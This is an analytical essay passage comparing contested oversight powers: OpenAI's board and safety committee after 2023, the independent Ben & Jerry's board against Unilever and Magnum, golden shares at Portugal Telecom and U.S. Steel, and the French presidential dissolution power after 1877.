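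Fried is right about the law, but in 2023 staff and a supplier constrained directors whom no investor could remove, and they could do so again. Weissman's claim was too strong even when he made it, because dismissing Altman was an attempt to impose the nonprofit's values. Kolter has since testified to two successful attempts, though both were small. Both men may be describing the board accurately if it has wide formal authority but little willingness to use it.

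The Foundation says its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and it credits the attorneys general with improving the framework. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, partly agreed. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Christiano asks outsiders to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and two undated, unexplained delays do little to meet that standard.

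### What has changed since 2023

The power to dismiss Altman has changed least. The Foundation would now act through the company's board, whose members it can replace. As in 2023, it would have to find a successor whom the staff would follow, and nothing since then suggests that it could.

The veto has legal backing that the old board lacked, and Christiano's arrival makes its use more likely. The larger difference is that employees have much less to gain from defeating it, because a halted release leaves the chief executive in place and the company intact. If an employee gains G from a successful revolt, instead of the 1 in the earlier model, a revolt happens only when the share of staff it needs is below G/(G + L). With L at 0.1, cutting G from 1 to 0.2 lowers that threshold from 0.91 to 0.67, so a revolt that needed nine employees in ten would no longer happen. Some staff might even side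 with the committee. Korbak and colleagues mention a petition for slower development, *Pacing the Frontier*, with 394 OpenAI signatories. That is a minority of a company with thousands of employees, but the 2023 board had no such group behind it.

The same formula shows that the veto is weak when a halt would be costly, because G grows with the cost of the halt. G would be small for a two-week delay and large for an indefinite stop to the company's main product shortly before a public share offering, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner. The committee has shown that it can get a short delay. It would need to win an indefinite stop, against a management that wanted to release the model, before anyone could say that OpenAI had rebuilt what it lost in 2023.

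## Ben & Jerry's independent board against its owner

OpenAI's directors lost to employees and investors who could leave, while the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream company, lost to its owner, which sold the business they were trying to restrict. The Ben & Jerry's directors kept their seats for more than three years after that defeat and won money and written promises from that owner. A new owner then changed the rules on who could serve on the board.

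### How the 2000 agreement divided control

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and made progressive causes part of the brand. Unilever, a multinational consumer-goods company, bought it in 2000. To win the deal, Unilever agreed to a board that it couldn't control. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever filled two of the eleven seats, one with the chief executive it had appointed, while independent directors held the other nine and elected their own successors. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to.

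| Subject | Who decided | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" | The mission could evolve, but only consistently with the company's history, and it had to stay nonpartisan |
| Brand | The board could block the chief executive on new products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark | A majority had to reasonably find the plan inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity |
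| Charitable giving | The board | Unilever guaranteed it for only ten years |
| Finance, operations and anything not listed | Unilever | Unilever could not stop the board from carrying out its own duties |
| Choice of chief executive | Unilever | It first had to consult the board in good faith |

The board had no staff or budget of its own. Every employee reported, directly or indirectly, to a chief executive whom Unilever chose, so the board's authority depended on that person's cooperation. But Unilever's chief counsel at the time, Ronald Soiefer, expected the board to last. "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," he said, as quoted in Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief for the former directors and the charity that the company funds.

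### Two decades without a public fight

According to a lawsuit the board filed in 2022, the chief executive proposed in 2008 to close the company's factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would devastate the local economy and conflict with the social mission, and Unilever kept the factory open, though it may have had other reasons. If the board's account is right, its influence went beyond its written powers, since closing a factory seems to be one of the operational decisions that the agreement left to Unilever.

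The directors also say they resisted cheaper ingredients and set standards that excluded genetically modified ones. Fried and Reiter report frequent tension in these years, and the directors sometimes considered suing. Still, both sides kept their disputes private until 2021, as one would expect if each thought an open fight would hurt it more than a compromise.

### The decision on sales in occupied territory

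Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under licence since the late 1980s, in Israel and in territory that Israel has occupied since 1967. In July 2020 the board passed a resolution telling management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. An amendment that October removed the territory from the licence, but Zinger kept selling there. Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers because of where they live.

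Shareholders later sued Unilever for not disclosing the 2020 resolution, and lost. According to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott*, the judge reasoned that Unilever still had operational control over whether to carry out the resolution. Although the board could decide that sales in the settlements were wrong, it needed Unilever to stop them.

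On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022, because selling in the occupied territory was inconsistent with its values. Without the directors' agreement, the chief executive added a line saying that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors didn't control the company's website, so they sent their objection to NBC News.

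Unilever's position is disputed. Fried and Reiter write that the board acted over Unilever's objections, while the directors say in their brief that Unilever supported the decision at first. Unilever publicly welcomed the promise to stay in Israel.

The directors presented the decision as a matter of human rights in occupied territory. Its opponents saw it as a boycott of Israel, partly because Israeli law made it hard to stop selling in the settlements without leaving the whole country. The two sides also disagree about whether the board had the power to make the decision. Fried and Reiter think it didn't, because the historical mission concerned matters such as sustainability, charity and farming, and because a position on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict is hardly nonpartisan. The directors point to a licensing agreement that required the board's consent before products could go on sale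 in countries with serious human rights abuses. That clause supports their claim that human rights abroad were always part of the mission, but it doesn't settle whether the board could end sales that had gone on for decades.

More than 30 American states had laws against doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever shares. Zinger sued in the United States. In Israel, Unilever and Ben & Jerry's faced two class actions and an investigation by the competition authority. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor whose fund was buying Unilever shares, advised Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Most of this pressure fell on Unilever, which couldn't dismiss the directors who had caused it.

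### Selling the business to escape the veto

In June 2022, six months before Zinger's licence was due to expire, Unilever settled with him by giving him the rights he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the occupied territory. He received the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones, but not the English name. He no longer needed a licence, so the board's refusal to renew it had no effect.

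A veto over how a company uses an asset is of little help once the company sells the asset to someone the veto doesn't bind. To prevent this, the veto holder needs a right to block the sale and a way to enforce that right before the sale closes. The directors believed that their authority over the trademark gave them this right. But they sued on 5 July 2022, after the sale had closed, and a court could have restored their control only by taking the business back from Zinger.

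The directors showed resolve by defying Unilever in public and then suing it, even though its two representatives on the board voted against the suit. But they lacked capacity, because Unilever controlled the assets, the staff and the chief executive. The trademark dispute might have shown that they also lacked the legal right, but the parties settled before a court could decide.

### What the board still won

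The December 2022 settlement did not change Zinger's business. To end the dispute, Unilever promised to respect the board's primary responsibility for the mission and brand, and to seek its approval for decisions that affected them. It also promised $5 million to human rights and humanitarian organisations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. In 2023 it agreed to pay Canaan Fair Trade a further $2 million a year for at least ten years. Some of that money would pay for almonds, which Canaan buys from Palestinian farmers. The board had failed to stop the sales, but it had obtained promises of at least $25 million.

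These promises didn't stop Unilever from opposing the board again. In 2023 it rejected the first two organisations Mittal chose, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. The following year it rejected two more. According to the directors' brief, Unilever also blocked four statements about Gaza, including a call for a ceasefire in December 2023. The brief says it blocked a post for Inauguration Day in January 2025 too, because the post mentioned Donald Trump. Unilever denies censoring the company. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), it said it had taken "reasonable steps" to resolve its differences with the board.

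The directors sued again in November 2024. By then Unilever was relying on the powers it had kept in 2000. The brief alleges that Peter ter Kulve, who ran its ice cream division, told Ben & Jerry's chief executive, Dave Stever, "You need to fix your board", and threatened to fire him if the directors didn't change. In March 2025 Unilever told the board that it intended to replace Stever, though it says he resigned voluntarily. In June Unilever cut off the foundation's funding, about $5 million a year, saying that the trustees had resisted basic oversight. The directors reply that Unilever had demanded the audit, the first in 24 years, during a lawsuit, and that the audit found no wrongdoing.

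If the directors' account is broadly right, the board could still make Unilever pay for a settlement but could no longer deter it. Even by Unilever's account, the prospect of another lawsuit didn't persuade it to accept Mittal's choice of charities.

### Removal through the bylaws

Unilever announced in March 2024 that it would spin off its ice cream brands into a new listed company, Magnum. The separation took effect on 6 December 2025. According to the brief, Magnum had told investors that Ben & Jerry's governance "will not change as a result of the Demerger".

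Between 12 and 15 December, Magnum imposed a nine-year limit on independent directors' service and counted the years they had already served. This removed Mittal from the board immediately and two more directors by the end of the month. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, which the directors said would give it control over their personal phones and social media. The remaining independent directors resigned in January 2026 rather than sign. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight directors had gone, leaving two linked to Magnum and Unilever.

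The former directors argue that this was in effect a removal. Under the merger agreement, the owner can remove an independent director at the request of a majority of the independent directors but "shall not otherwise remove any member" of the board. Nobody made such a request. Magnum maintains that it amended the bylaws lawfully. It also defends Mittal's departure by accusing her of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation and says that they set out to discredit her for supporting Palestinian rights.

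On 21 August 2026, US District Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the 2024 lawsuit and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He held that neither the independent directors nor the foundation could sue on the company's behalf. The directors' lawyers had warned that this reading would make the board's rights illusory, because only Unilever, or a chief executive it chose, could then sue Unilever for breaking the agreement. The court answered that the board's powers were "in tension" with the limits on its right to sue, but that the agreement listed those powers exhaustively and suing for the company wasn't among them, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026).

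The ruling was based on who had the right to bring the claims, so it doesn't show that the directors' allegations of censorship were false. Castel also let the former directors challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed settlement payments on their own behalf. A court could therefore still find their removal unlawful.

### The "double trouble" thesis

Fried and Reiter use Ben & Jerry's to argue against what they call self-appointed mission guardians, people who choose their own successors and may put a mission ahead of investors' profits. Fried and Reiter think such people may do too much, as well as give in to commercial pressure, which is what critics usually expect. Investors can't replace these guardians, and no pay scheme can properly reward them for serving a mission that nobody can measure. The guardians may therefore harm both investors and their own cause, which Fried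 and Reiter call "double trouble". They extend the argument to OpenAI's 2023 board and to Anthropic's decision to let investors remove its trust.

The claim that the directors defeated their own aim is fairly convincing. They wanted the ice cream out of the occupied territory, and Zinger can now sell it there for as long as he likes. According to the brief, this is Unilever's fault because it sold the business without the board's consent. But a board needs to know whether it can enforce its rights before it challenges its owner, and the directors apparently didn't know. They did win money for Palestinian farmers, and Fried and Reiter acknowledge that taking a stand may have mattered more to them than succeeding. If so, it is too strong to call the result "the opposite of their mission".

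The harm to investors is much harder to measure. Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value within a very short period. Its shares fell by as much as 6% in July 2021, or $9 billion for a company worth about $150 billion. However, Unilever published disappointing results around the same time, and the headline of the article Fried and Reiter cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices. Gioino gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. That longer period includes even more unrelated events, such as Unilever's failed bid for a division of the drug company GSK.

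Gioino puts the state pension funds' holdings at almost $1 billion, less than 1% of Unilever's value. Selling them would not have destroyed that value, since other investors bought the shares. The lawsuits and lost management time did hurt Unilever, but neither source separates the boycott's effect from other influences on the share price. The boycott's effect could have been a small fraction of $10 billion.

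Fried discloses in the paper that he has worked as an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes, but he doesn't name the dispute or the side that called him. The paper also describes Mittal as "anti-Israel" without attributing the label to anyone else. These facts give more reason for caution about the paper's judgement of the directors' motives than about its account of the contracts, which is detailed and mostly easy to check.

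Fried and Reiter find only three companies of this kind, and only two, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, where investors had no agreed way to remove the guardians. They leave out Hershey and Novo Nordisk, which also answer to mission-driven owners, because those missions fit well with profit. Their thesis therefore concerns companies where a sharp conflict already exists, and two failures are too few to show how often such conflicts end badly. They also say that guardians may work well for long periods, as they did at Ben & Jerry's for two decades.

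If the courts uphold Magnum's change to the bylaws, investors were never as powerless as the thesis assumes, and Unilever could perhaps have removed the directors in 2021. Fried and Reiter answer that the change may be unlawful and that everyone treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years. That is a fair reply about the harm done in those years, but it means the case is partly about an owner that didn't know how much power it had, or didn't dare to test it.

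### Why the power outlasted its defeat

Three and a half years passed between the sale to Zinger and the change to the bylaws. A power too weak to stop an owner can still cost the owner money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sale is worth $100 million to the owner. The directors have a 5% chance of reversing it in court, a reversal would cost the owner $200 million, and defending the lawsuit would cost $5 million. The expected cost of the sale is $15 million (0.05 × 200 + 5), so the owner goes ahead with it but will pay up to $15 million to settle.

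In 2022 no court had ruled on whether the directors could sue in the company's name, which gave Unilever a reason to settle. The directors may have had bargaining power as late as 2025. Their brief alleges that Unilever offered Mittal a prominent position at a new nonprofit, with millions of dollars in funding, if she resigned and the directors dropped their lawsuit. Castel's ruling has since removed most of that power, because the owner has little reason to settle a claim that the directors can't bring.

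The spin-off probably explains the timing of the removal better than the 2022 defeat does. Magnum had warned prospective investors that Ben & Jerry's governance might pose risks to its reputation and operations. The brief quotes a Unilever executive telling Stever in February 2025 that the board's behaviour would make a public listing harder. Fried and Reiter add that Magnum is less prominent than Unilever, so it may have been freer to act. The failed use also mattered, because it had shown that an owner could override the board and survive the lawsuit. It is impossible to know whether a quieter board would have kept its seats after 2022.

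The board still exists. In late August 2026, days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors. Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*, lists their experience in environmental and social justice, civil rights, economic equity and free speech. Wells-Spackman (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* that the company also signalled it would replace the foundation. Cohen says the company added the directors improperly to weaken the mission's independence. A company spokesperson replied that the appointments follow the merger agreement.

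The new directors took their seats after the owner had forced out their predecessors, and unless a higher court disagrees with Judge Castel, they can't sue on the company's behalf if Magnum overrules them. They may still be as committed to the mission as the old directors were.

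## Golden shares at Portugal Telecom and U.S. Steel

The directors of Ben & Jerry's believed that their authority over the trademark let them block a sale, but the merger agreement did not clearly give them that power. A golden share usually removes this kind of doubt because the company's articles list the decisions that need the consent of the golden share's holder, and a decision made without that consent has no legal force.

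### Where the device came from

The British government devised golden shares in the early 1980s for companies it was privatising, because it feared unwelcome buyers would take them over soon afterwards. Such a share typically has a face value of £1 and pays no dividend. Some versions cap the stake any one investor may hold, while others require consent before the company sells important assets. Other governments copied the idea for businesses they considered strategic. Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, give Britain's share in the defence company BAE Systems and France's in Thales as examples.

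A golden share protects only what its wording covers. The British government's share in Britoil, a North Sea oil producer, let it outvote everyone else on the choice of directors if one investor gained control, but it did not stop anyone from buying the other shares. When BP began buying them in December 1987, the Treasury said it would use the golden share to keep BP from controlling the board. BP kept buying, and by February 1988 it owned most of the company. The Treasury then gave way in exchange for promises, including that BP would keep a base in Glasgow and spend money on North Sea exploration, and the takeover went ahead for about £2.5 billion. Both sides had a reason to settle, since BP had paid for a business it couldn't run and the government would otherwise have had to oversee an oil company against its owner's wishes.

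### Telefónica's bid for Vivo

Portugal Telecom, the former state telephone monopoly, and its Spanish rival Telefónica each owned half of a holding company that controlled Vivo, Brazil's largest mobile operator. Telefónica wanted the other half to combine Vivo with its own fixed-line business in São Paulo. The Portuguese state held 500 special shares in Portugal Telecom, out of roughly 897 million. These shares gave the state a veto over a range of major decisions, including sales of holdings large enough to need a shareholder vote.

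| Date in 2010 | Event | Price for Portugal Telecom's half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May | Telefónica makes its first offer, and Portugal Telecom's board rejects it | €5.7 billion |
| 1 June | Telefónica raises the offer | €6.5 billion |
| 29 June | Telefónica raises it again, the night before the shareholders meet | €7.15 billion |
| 30 June | About 74% of votes favour the sale, and the government vetoes it | €7.15 billion |
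| 8 July | The European Court of Justice rules against the golden share | €7.15 billion |
| 16 July | The offer lapses | None |
| 28 July | The two companies agree on a sale | €7.5 billion |

Prime Minister José Sócrates defended the veto, saying that Vivo was strategically important to Portugal Telecom and to the country. Telefónica called the veto unlawful.

The ruling came eight days after the veto, but the European Commission had started the case in 2008, long before the bid. In *Commission v Portugal*, the government argued that it needed the share to keep the telephone network available in a crisis, such as a war or a terrorist attack. The Court accepted that this could be a legitimate aim. But Portugal had not explained how the share would serve it, and neither the law nor the company's articles set out when the state could use its rights. Investors therefore couldn't know when to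 expect a veto. The Court found that such wide discretion restricted the free movement of capital more than the aim could justify.

The ruling did not cancel the veto. In such cases, the Court declares that a state has broken EU law and leaves the state to correct the breach, with fines possible if it doesn't. Telefónica could have waited for Portugal to comply or gone to a Portuguese court. Instead, it let its offer lapse, kept negotiating and agreed to pay more.

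Portugal kept the golden share for another year. In May 2011 it accepted a €78 billion rescue from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund, and agreed in return to give up such rights by the end of July. The government abolished them by decree in July at Portugal Telecom, the electricity company EDP and the oil company Galp. The Court had ruled against the EDP share in November 2010, and it ruled against the Galp share a year later, so the legal defect was not limited to Portugal Telecom, where the state had used its veto.

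### What four weeks of delay were worth

The final price was €350 million, or about 5%, above the offer that the government had vetoed. The gain may have been smaller, because Telefónica paid in three instalments, with the last €2 billion due in October 2011. At an interest rate of 5%, the two later payments were worth about €115 million less to Portugal Telecom than if Telefónica had made them on completion.

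The government could also say that it had kept Portugal Telecom in Brazil. On the day of the sale, the company announced that it would invest up to €3.75 billion for about 22% of Oi, another Brazilian operator. The delay gave the company time to arrange this, though it could also have sold its half of Vivo on 30 June and looked for a replacement to buy with the proceeds. Portugal Telecom gave up joint control of the market leader for a minority stake in a weaker rival. The investment turned out badly, and Oi sought protection from its creditors in 2016. Sócrates could not have known that in 2010, but it makes the veto hard to defend by its results.

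The golden share may have been worth more before the government used it. Telefónica raised its offer by €1.45 billion between May and the vote, four times as much as it added afterwards. The government had made its opposition known, and Telefónica may have hoped that a higher offer would win a shareholder majority large enough to make a veto too embarrassing. But Portugal Telecom's board and some of its largest shareholders were holding out for more money, which could explain the increases even without the golden share.

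The veto probably raised the price Telefónica paid for Vivo, for much the same reason that Unilever paid to settle with the Ben & Jerry's board. Telefónica had a strong legal position but wanted Vivo soon, and €350 million was a small addition to a €7.15 billion purchase.

### Why Belgium's golden shares survived

The Court had published its requirements eight years earlier, on 4 June 2002, when it decided three cases about special state rights in privatised companies. Portugal and France lost, and Belgium won.

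France required investors to get the economy minister's approval before passing certain ownership thresholds in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, and let the minister oppose the sale of key assets. The rules set no criteria for either decision. Portugal's laws limited foreign ownership of privatised companies and required official approval for large stakes.

Belgium's golden shares, the subject of Case C-503/99, covered a pipeline operator and the gas company Distrigaz. The Court gave several reasons for upholding them:

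- The aim was specific. Belgium wanted to secure its energy supply in a crisis, and the minister could act only if a decision threatened the country's energy policy.
- The powers applied to particular assets, such as the pipelines, and to management decisions about them. They didn't restrict who could buy shares in the companies.
- The companies didn't need advance approval. They notified the minister of a planned transfer, and the minister had 21 days to object.
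- The minister had to give formal reasons, which the companies could challenge in court.

The Court applied the stricter half of this case law to other countries. Britain had to give up its share in the airport operator BAA in 2003, and Spain gave up rights over companies in telecoms, banking and tobacco (Fortune, 2025). In the BAA case, Britain argued that its share was an ordinary private company law arrangement that investors accepted when they bought in. The Court disagreed because the state had used its public powers to put the share's terms into BAA's articles of association. Britain still has golden shares in BAE Systems, Rolls-Royce and two dockyards. EU law gave states more freedom to protect the arms industry.

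Portugal therefore had ample warning that its share in Portugal Telecom was vulnerable. It could have rewritten the share's terms on the Belgian model, with a power to protect the domestic network and a deadline for objections. But those terms would not have let it stop the sale of Vivo, because selling a Brazilian mobile operator did not endanger telephone service in Portugal. A power with narrow triggers is easier to defend in court partly because it excludes uses like this one.

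In 2014 Portugal adopted a replacement law that lets the government oppose purchases of strategic assets in energy, transport and communications. The law sets criteria and deadlines and applies only to buyers from outside the European Economic Area, so it would not affect a Spanish company such as Telefónica.

### The American government's first golden share

In December 2023 Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed to buy U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers for national security risks, couldn't agree on what conditions to impose. President Joe Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025. His successor, Donald Trump, had also opposed it, but allowed it that June after the companies signed a national security agreement and gave the government a golden share.

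The agreement is confidential, but Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the consent clause from the company's charter as it stood in June 2025. The main terms are more precise than anything in Portugal Telecom's articles of association.

| Decision that needs consent | How long the restriction lasts |
|---|---|
| Closing, idling or selling Granite City Works in Illinois | Until 18 June 2027 |
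| Closing, idling or selling any other listed production site | Until 18 June 2035 |
| Cutting employees' base salaries | Until 18 June 2030 |
| Reducing or delaying the promised investments | No end date in the clause |
| Moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh or the legal domicile abroad | No end date in the clause |
| Letting average prices over six months fall below 85% of a market index | No end date in the clause |

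Anything the company does without the required consent is "null and void". The clause on plants makes exceptions for temporary idling and for events outside the company's control. The government may also appoint one director. Friedman and colleagues describe a separate committee of three independent directors that monitors compliance and reports to the government.

Unusually, the clause names its holder. While Trump is president, consent must come from "Donald J. Trump" or someone he designates. Under any other president, it must come from the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House said the share belonged to whoever was president, but the Associated Press's *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025) noted that the wording doesn't support this. After Trump leaves office, challengers will therefore have to judge the resolve of a different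 holder, even if nobody amends the charter.

### The threat over Granite City

The first test came within three months, in early September 2025, when U.S. Steel said Granite City Works would stop processing slabs, the thick blocks of steel it makes into sheet. The company planned to concentrate that work at its mills in Pennsylvania and Indiana. Granite City had made no steel of its own since 2023, when U.S. Steel idled the plant's last working blast furnace.

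On 19 September the company reversed the decision and said it would supply the plant "indefinitely". The Wall Street Journal first reported that the government was behind the change (Paoli, 2025, *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel*). Three days later the White House confirmed that it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had delivered the message. U.S. Steel said only that it had found a solution, and declined to discuss its conversations with the government (Associated Press, 2025, *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant*).

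According to the White House, the company gave in to a threat, so no one learned whether a formal refusal of consent would hold up legally. U.S. Steel had not announced a closure, and it might have argued that a plant without slabs was only temporarily idle, or that it wasn't idling the plant because it had promised to keep all of the roughly 800 workers on full pay. The United Steelworkers accused it of trying to "wiggle out" of its commitments, while U.S. Steel said it was complying with the agreement.

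The government then improved its ability to monitor the company. In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, dated 20 November, Trump (2025) assigned the consent rights to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the board. A government director should hear of a planned closure before the public does, when the company has less to lose by reversing the decision.

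In December 2025 U.S. Steel decided to restart one of Granite City's blast furnaces, which began producing again in March 2026. U.S. Steel (2026) credited customer demand and said it had hired about 400 people. The Congressional Research Service's *Nippon Steel's Acquisition of U.S. Steel* (2026) notes that Nippon had not publicly considered this investment when it bought the company. The golden share may have contributed, because a company that must keep a plant open has more reason to find work for it. But the government had also raised tariffs on imported steel, which could have increased demand by itself. Either way, the restart makes the intervention look less expensive to U.S. Steel than it did in September.

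No later veto appears to have become public in 2026, but the share came up in that year's labour negotiations. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, argued that it gave the union leverage because workers began the talks with protections against closures and moves abroad that they would normally have to bargain for. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), which republished his comments from Bloomberg Law, also notes that the share does not stop U.S. Steel from moving work to its non-union plants in the United States, one of the union's main fears about the takeover. Velazquez called the share a "wild card" in the hands of a president who is not reliably pro-union.

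In November the United Steelworkers and U.S. Steel reached a tentative contract for more than 10,000 workers at 13 sites. It includes $4.5 billion of investment at unionised plants, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026). The golden share does not protect the union against a shift to non-union plants, but the union may have obtained some of that protection through bargaining.

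### Why U.S. Steel gave way and Telefónica did not

The two governments asked for very different sacrifices. Portugal wanted shareholders to turn down €7.15 billion, about Portugal Telecom's entire market value. The United States wanted U.S. Steel to keep sending slabs to one plant. The charter protected that plant for only 21 more months, and the company had promised to keep paying its workers even if the slabs stopped.

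Such stakes determine how good a challenger's chances must be for defiance to be worthwhile. Suppose that U.S. Steel stood to gain 1 by defying the government successfully and to lose 10 by failing, because a fight could damage the government's goodwill on tariffs and permits. It would have needed a better than about 91% chance of winning. If the numbers were reversed, as they may have been for Telefónica, a chance of just over 9% would be enough. These figures are invented, but they suggest why Telefónica might have persisted even if its legal case had been much weaker.

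Its case was very good, because a court outside Portugal's control was about to rule on the share. No such ruling was pending for U.S. Steel. *Commission v Portugal* was decided on the lack of criteria for using the share, whereas American law lets the president decide what threatens national security and bars courts from reviewing that finding. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, an April 2026 *Harvard Law Review* analysis, concludes that a challenge would probably fail. Courts can still review the terms of a national security agreement and hear some constitutional claims, but the analysis finds no obvious constitutional right that this agreement violates. It also stresses that the company consented to the terms, an argument that Britain made unsuccessfully in the BAA case.

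The analysis openly favours golden shares, and it overstates the danger at Granite City by saying that 800 employees would soon be out of work. Its legal argument doesn't depend on that error, but the argument concerns whether the government may hold the share at all. A court could accept it and still find that a particular decision falls outside the consent clause.

The American government was also better able to sustain a refusal. It sets the steel tariffs that protect U.S. Steel, and the charter makes the promised investments conditional on permits. Portugal had little to offer shareholders in place of Telefónica's money. About three quarters of the votes at Portugal Telecom had gone against the government's position, whereas Nippon owned all of U.S. Steel and had no outside shareholders to rally against the veto. The union and the local member of Congress also wanted the Granite City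 plant to keep working.

Granite City is therefore weak evidence about how the share would fare in a costly dispute. Such a dispute would most likely arise over the roughly $11 billion that Nippon promised to invest by 2028. The Congressional Research Service warns that demand may not keep up with the steelmaking capacity that companies plan to add in the United States, which would make old mills less profitable and new ones harder to justify. Soon after the deal, the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, published an article that raised the question of how the government would make Nippon invest if it stopped. The charter can void a decision to cancel a new furnace, but someone would still have to pay for the furnace and build it.

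## Constitutional powers after a lost confrontation in France, Britain and Canada

The golden share in U.S. Steel is eighteen months old, so nobody knows how it would fare after a serious defeat. Constitutional powers have much longer records. A French president in 1877, the British House of Lords in 1909 and a Canadian governor general in 1926 each used a reserved power and lost the confrontation that followed. Those resisting in each case included voters, who could change the balance of power in a way that a company's staff or investors cannot.

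### France: the dissolution of 1877

The constitutional laws of 1875 let France's president dissolve the Chamber of Deputies, the elected lower house, if the Senate agreed. The president, Marshal Patrice de MacMahon, was a monarchist, and the Senate had a narrow conservative majority, but the Chamber elected in 1876 was firmly republican. On 16 May 1877 MacMahon sent the prime minister, Jules Simon, a letter reproaching him for not defending a press law that the Chamber wanted to repeal. Simon resigned, although he still had the Chamber's support, and MacMahon replaced him with a conservative, the duc de Broglie. In protest, 363 republican deputies signed a manifesto. The Senate approved dissolution by 149 votes to 130, and MacMahon dissolved the Chamber on 25 June.

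The two sides disagreed about whether ministers answered to the Chamber alone or also to the president. In *La Troisième République*, the constitutional lawyer Lemaire concludes that both readings of the 1875 laws are legally sound and that only the political fight could decide between them. Broglie's government dismissed 1,743 mayors, prosecuted newspapers and endorsed official candidates, but in October the republicans won 323 of the 531 seats.

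MacMahon held out for another six weeks. He considered a second dissolution, but the president of the Senate told him that the Senate would not consent again. His allies were divided over whether to rule by force, and he couldn't count on the army. On 13 December he accepted a government that the republicans could support. He resigned in January 1879, after the republicans had won the Senate too. Voters had first rejected his judgement, and he then lost the capacity to continue the confrontation because he had no lawful next step without the Senate.

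The Third Republic lasted until 1940, and none of its later presidents dissolved the Chamber.

### MacMahon's defeat or Grévy's renunciation

MacMahon's successor, Jules Grévy, told the Senate on 6 February 1879 that he would "never enter into conflict with the national will" as its constitutional bodies expressed it. This was generally understood as a promise not to dissolve the Chamber. According to Lemaire, most later presidents accepted the same limit, and the jurist Marcel Prélot named the resulting regime the "Grévy Constitution". This raises the question of whether the power lapsed because of MacMahon's defeat or Grévy's promise.

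The defeat had already weakened the power of dissolution considerably before Grévy renounced it. MacMahon remained president for more than a year after giving way, but he could not have repeated the dissolution during that time even if he had wanted to. In December 1877 he had also told parliament that dissolution could not be a normal way of governing. Grévy himself owed his office to the defeat. Deputies and senators elected the president, and they chose a man who had proposed in 1848 that there be no president at all. When the winners of a confrontation choose the next holder of the power, that holder's renunciation is partly a consequence of the failure.

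But the defeat can't explain sixty years of disuse unless later presidents had a reason to keep heeding it. The Senate was at times more conservative than the Chamber, and it brought down left-wing governments in 1896 and 1937. A president with willing ministers might have obtained its consent to a dissolution on such an occasion, but none tried. Grévy's promise probably mattered because it was public. It turned MacMahon's defeat into a rule that deputies expected every president to follow, and they could treat any breach as an attack on the Republic. Still, the politicians who defended the rule usually invoked MacMahon. The former minister César Campinchi popularised the saying that the Chamber would not be dissolved as long as MacMahon was dead.

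A third explanation is that the president depended on his ministers, which would have weakened the power even without the crisis. Every presidential act needed a minister's signature, and ministers answered to the Chamber. Jean Casimir-Perier, who resigned the presidency in 1895 after about six months, wrote that a president who wanted a dissolution had to give it up if his ministers disagreed. He called the president "a constitutional bogeyman" with "a scabbard without a sword". Lemaire adds that a president chosen by parliamentarians had no democratic standing of his own to match theirs.

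The later history of French dissolution helps separate these causes. The 1946 constitution allowed dissolution only after two government crises within eighteen months. Prime Minister Edgar Faure used it in December 1955, 78 years after MacMahon, and his own party expelled him. The 1958 constitution then let the president dissolve the National Assembly without the Senate's consent or a minister's signature. Charles de Gaulle did so in 1962 and won the election. Jacques Chirac did so in 1997 and lost, as MacMahon had, and had to appoint a prime minister from the other side. The power survived that defeat, and Emmanuel Macron used it in June 2024, when the president's side again lost seats.

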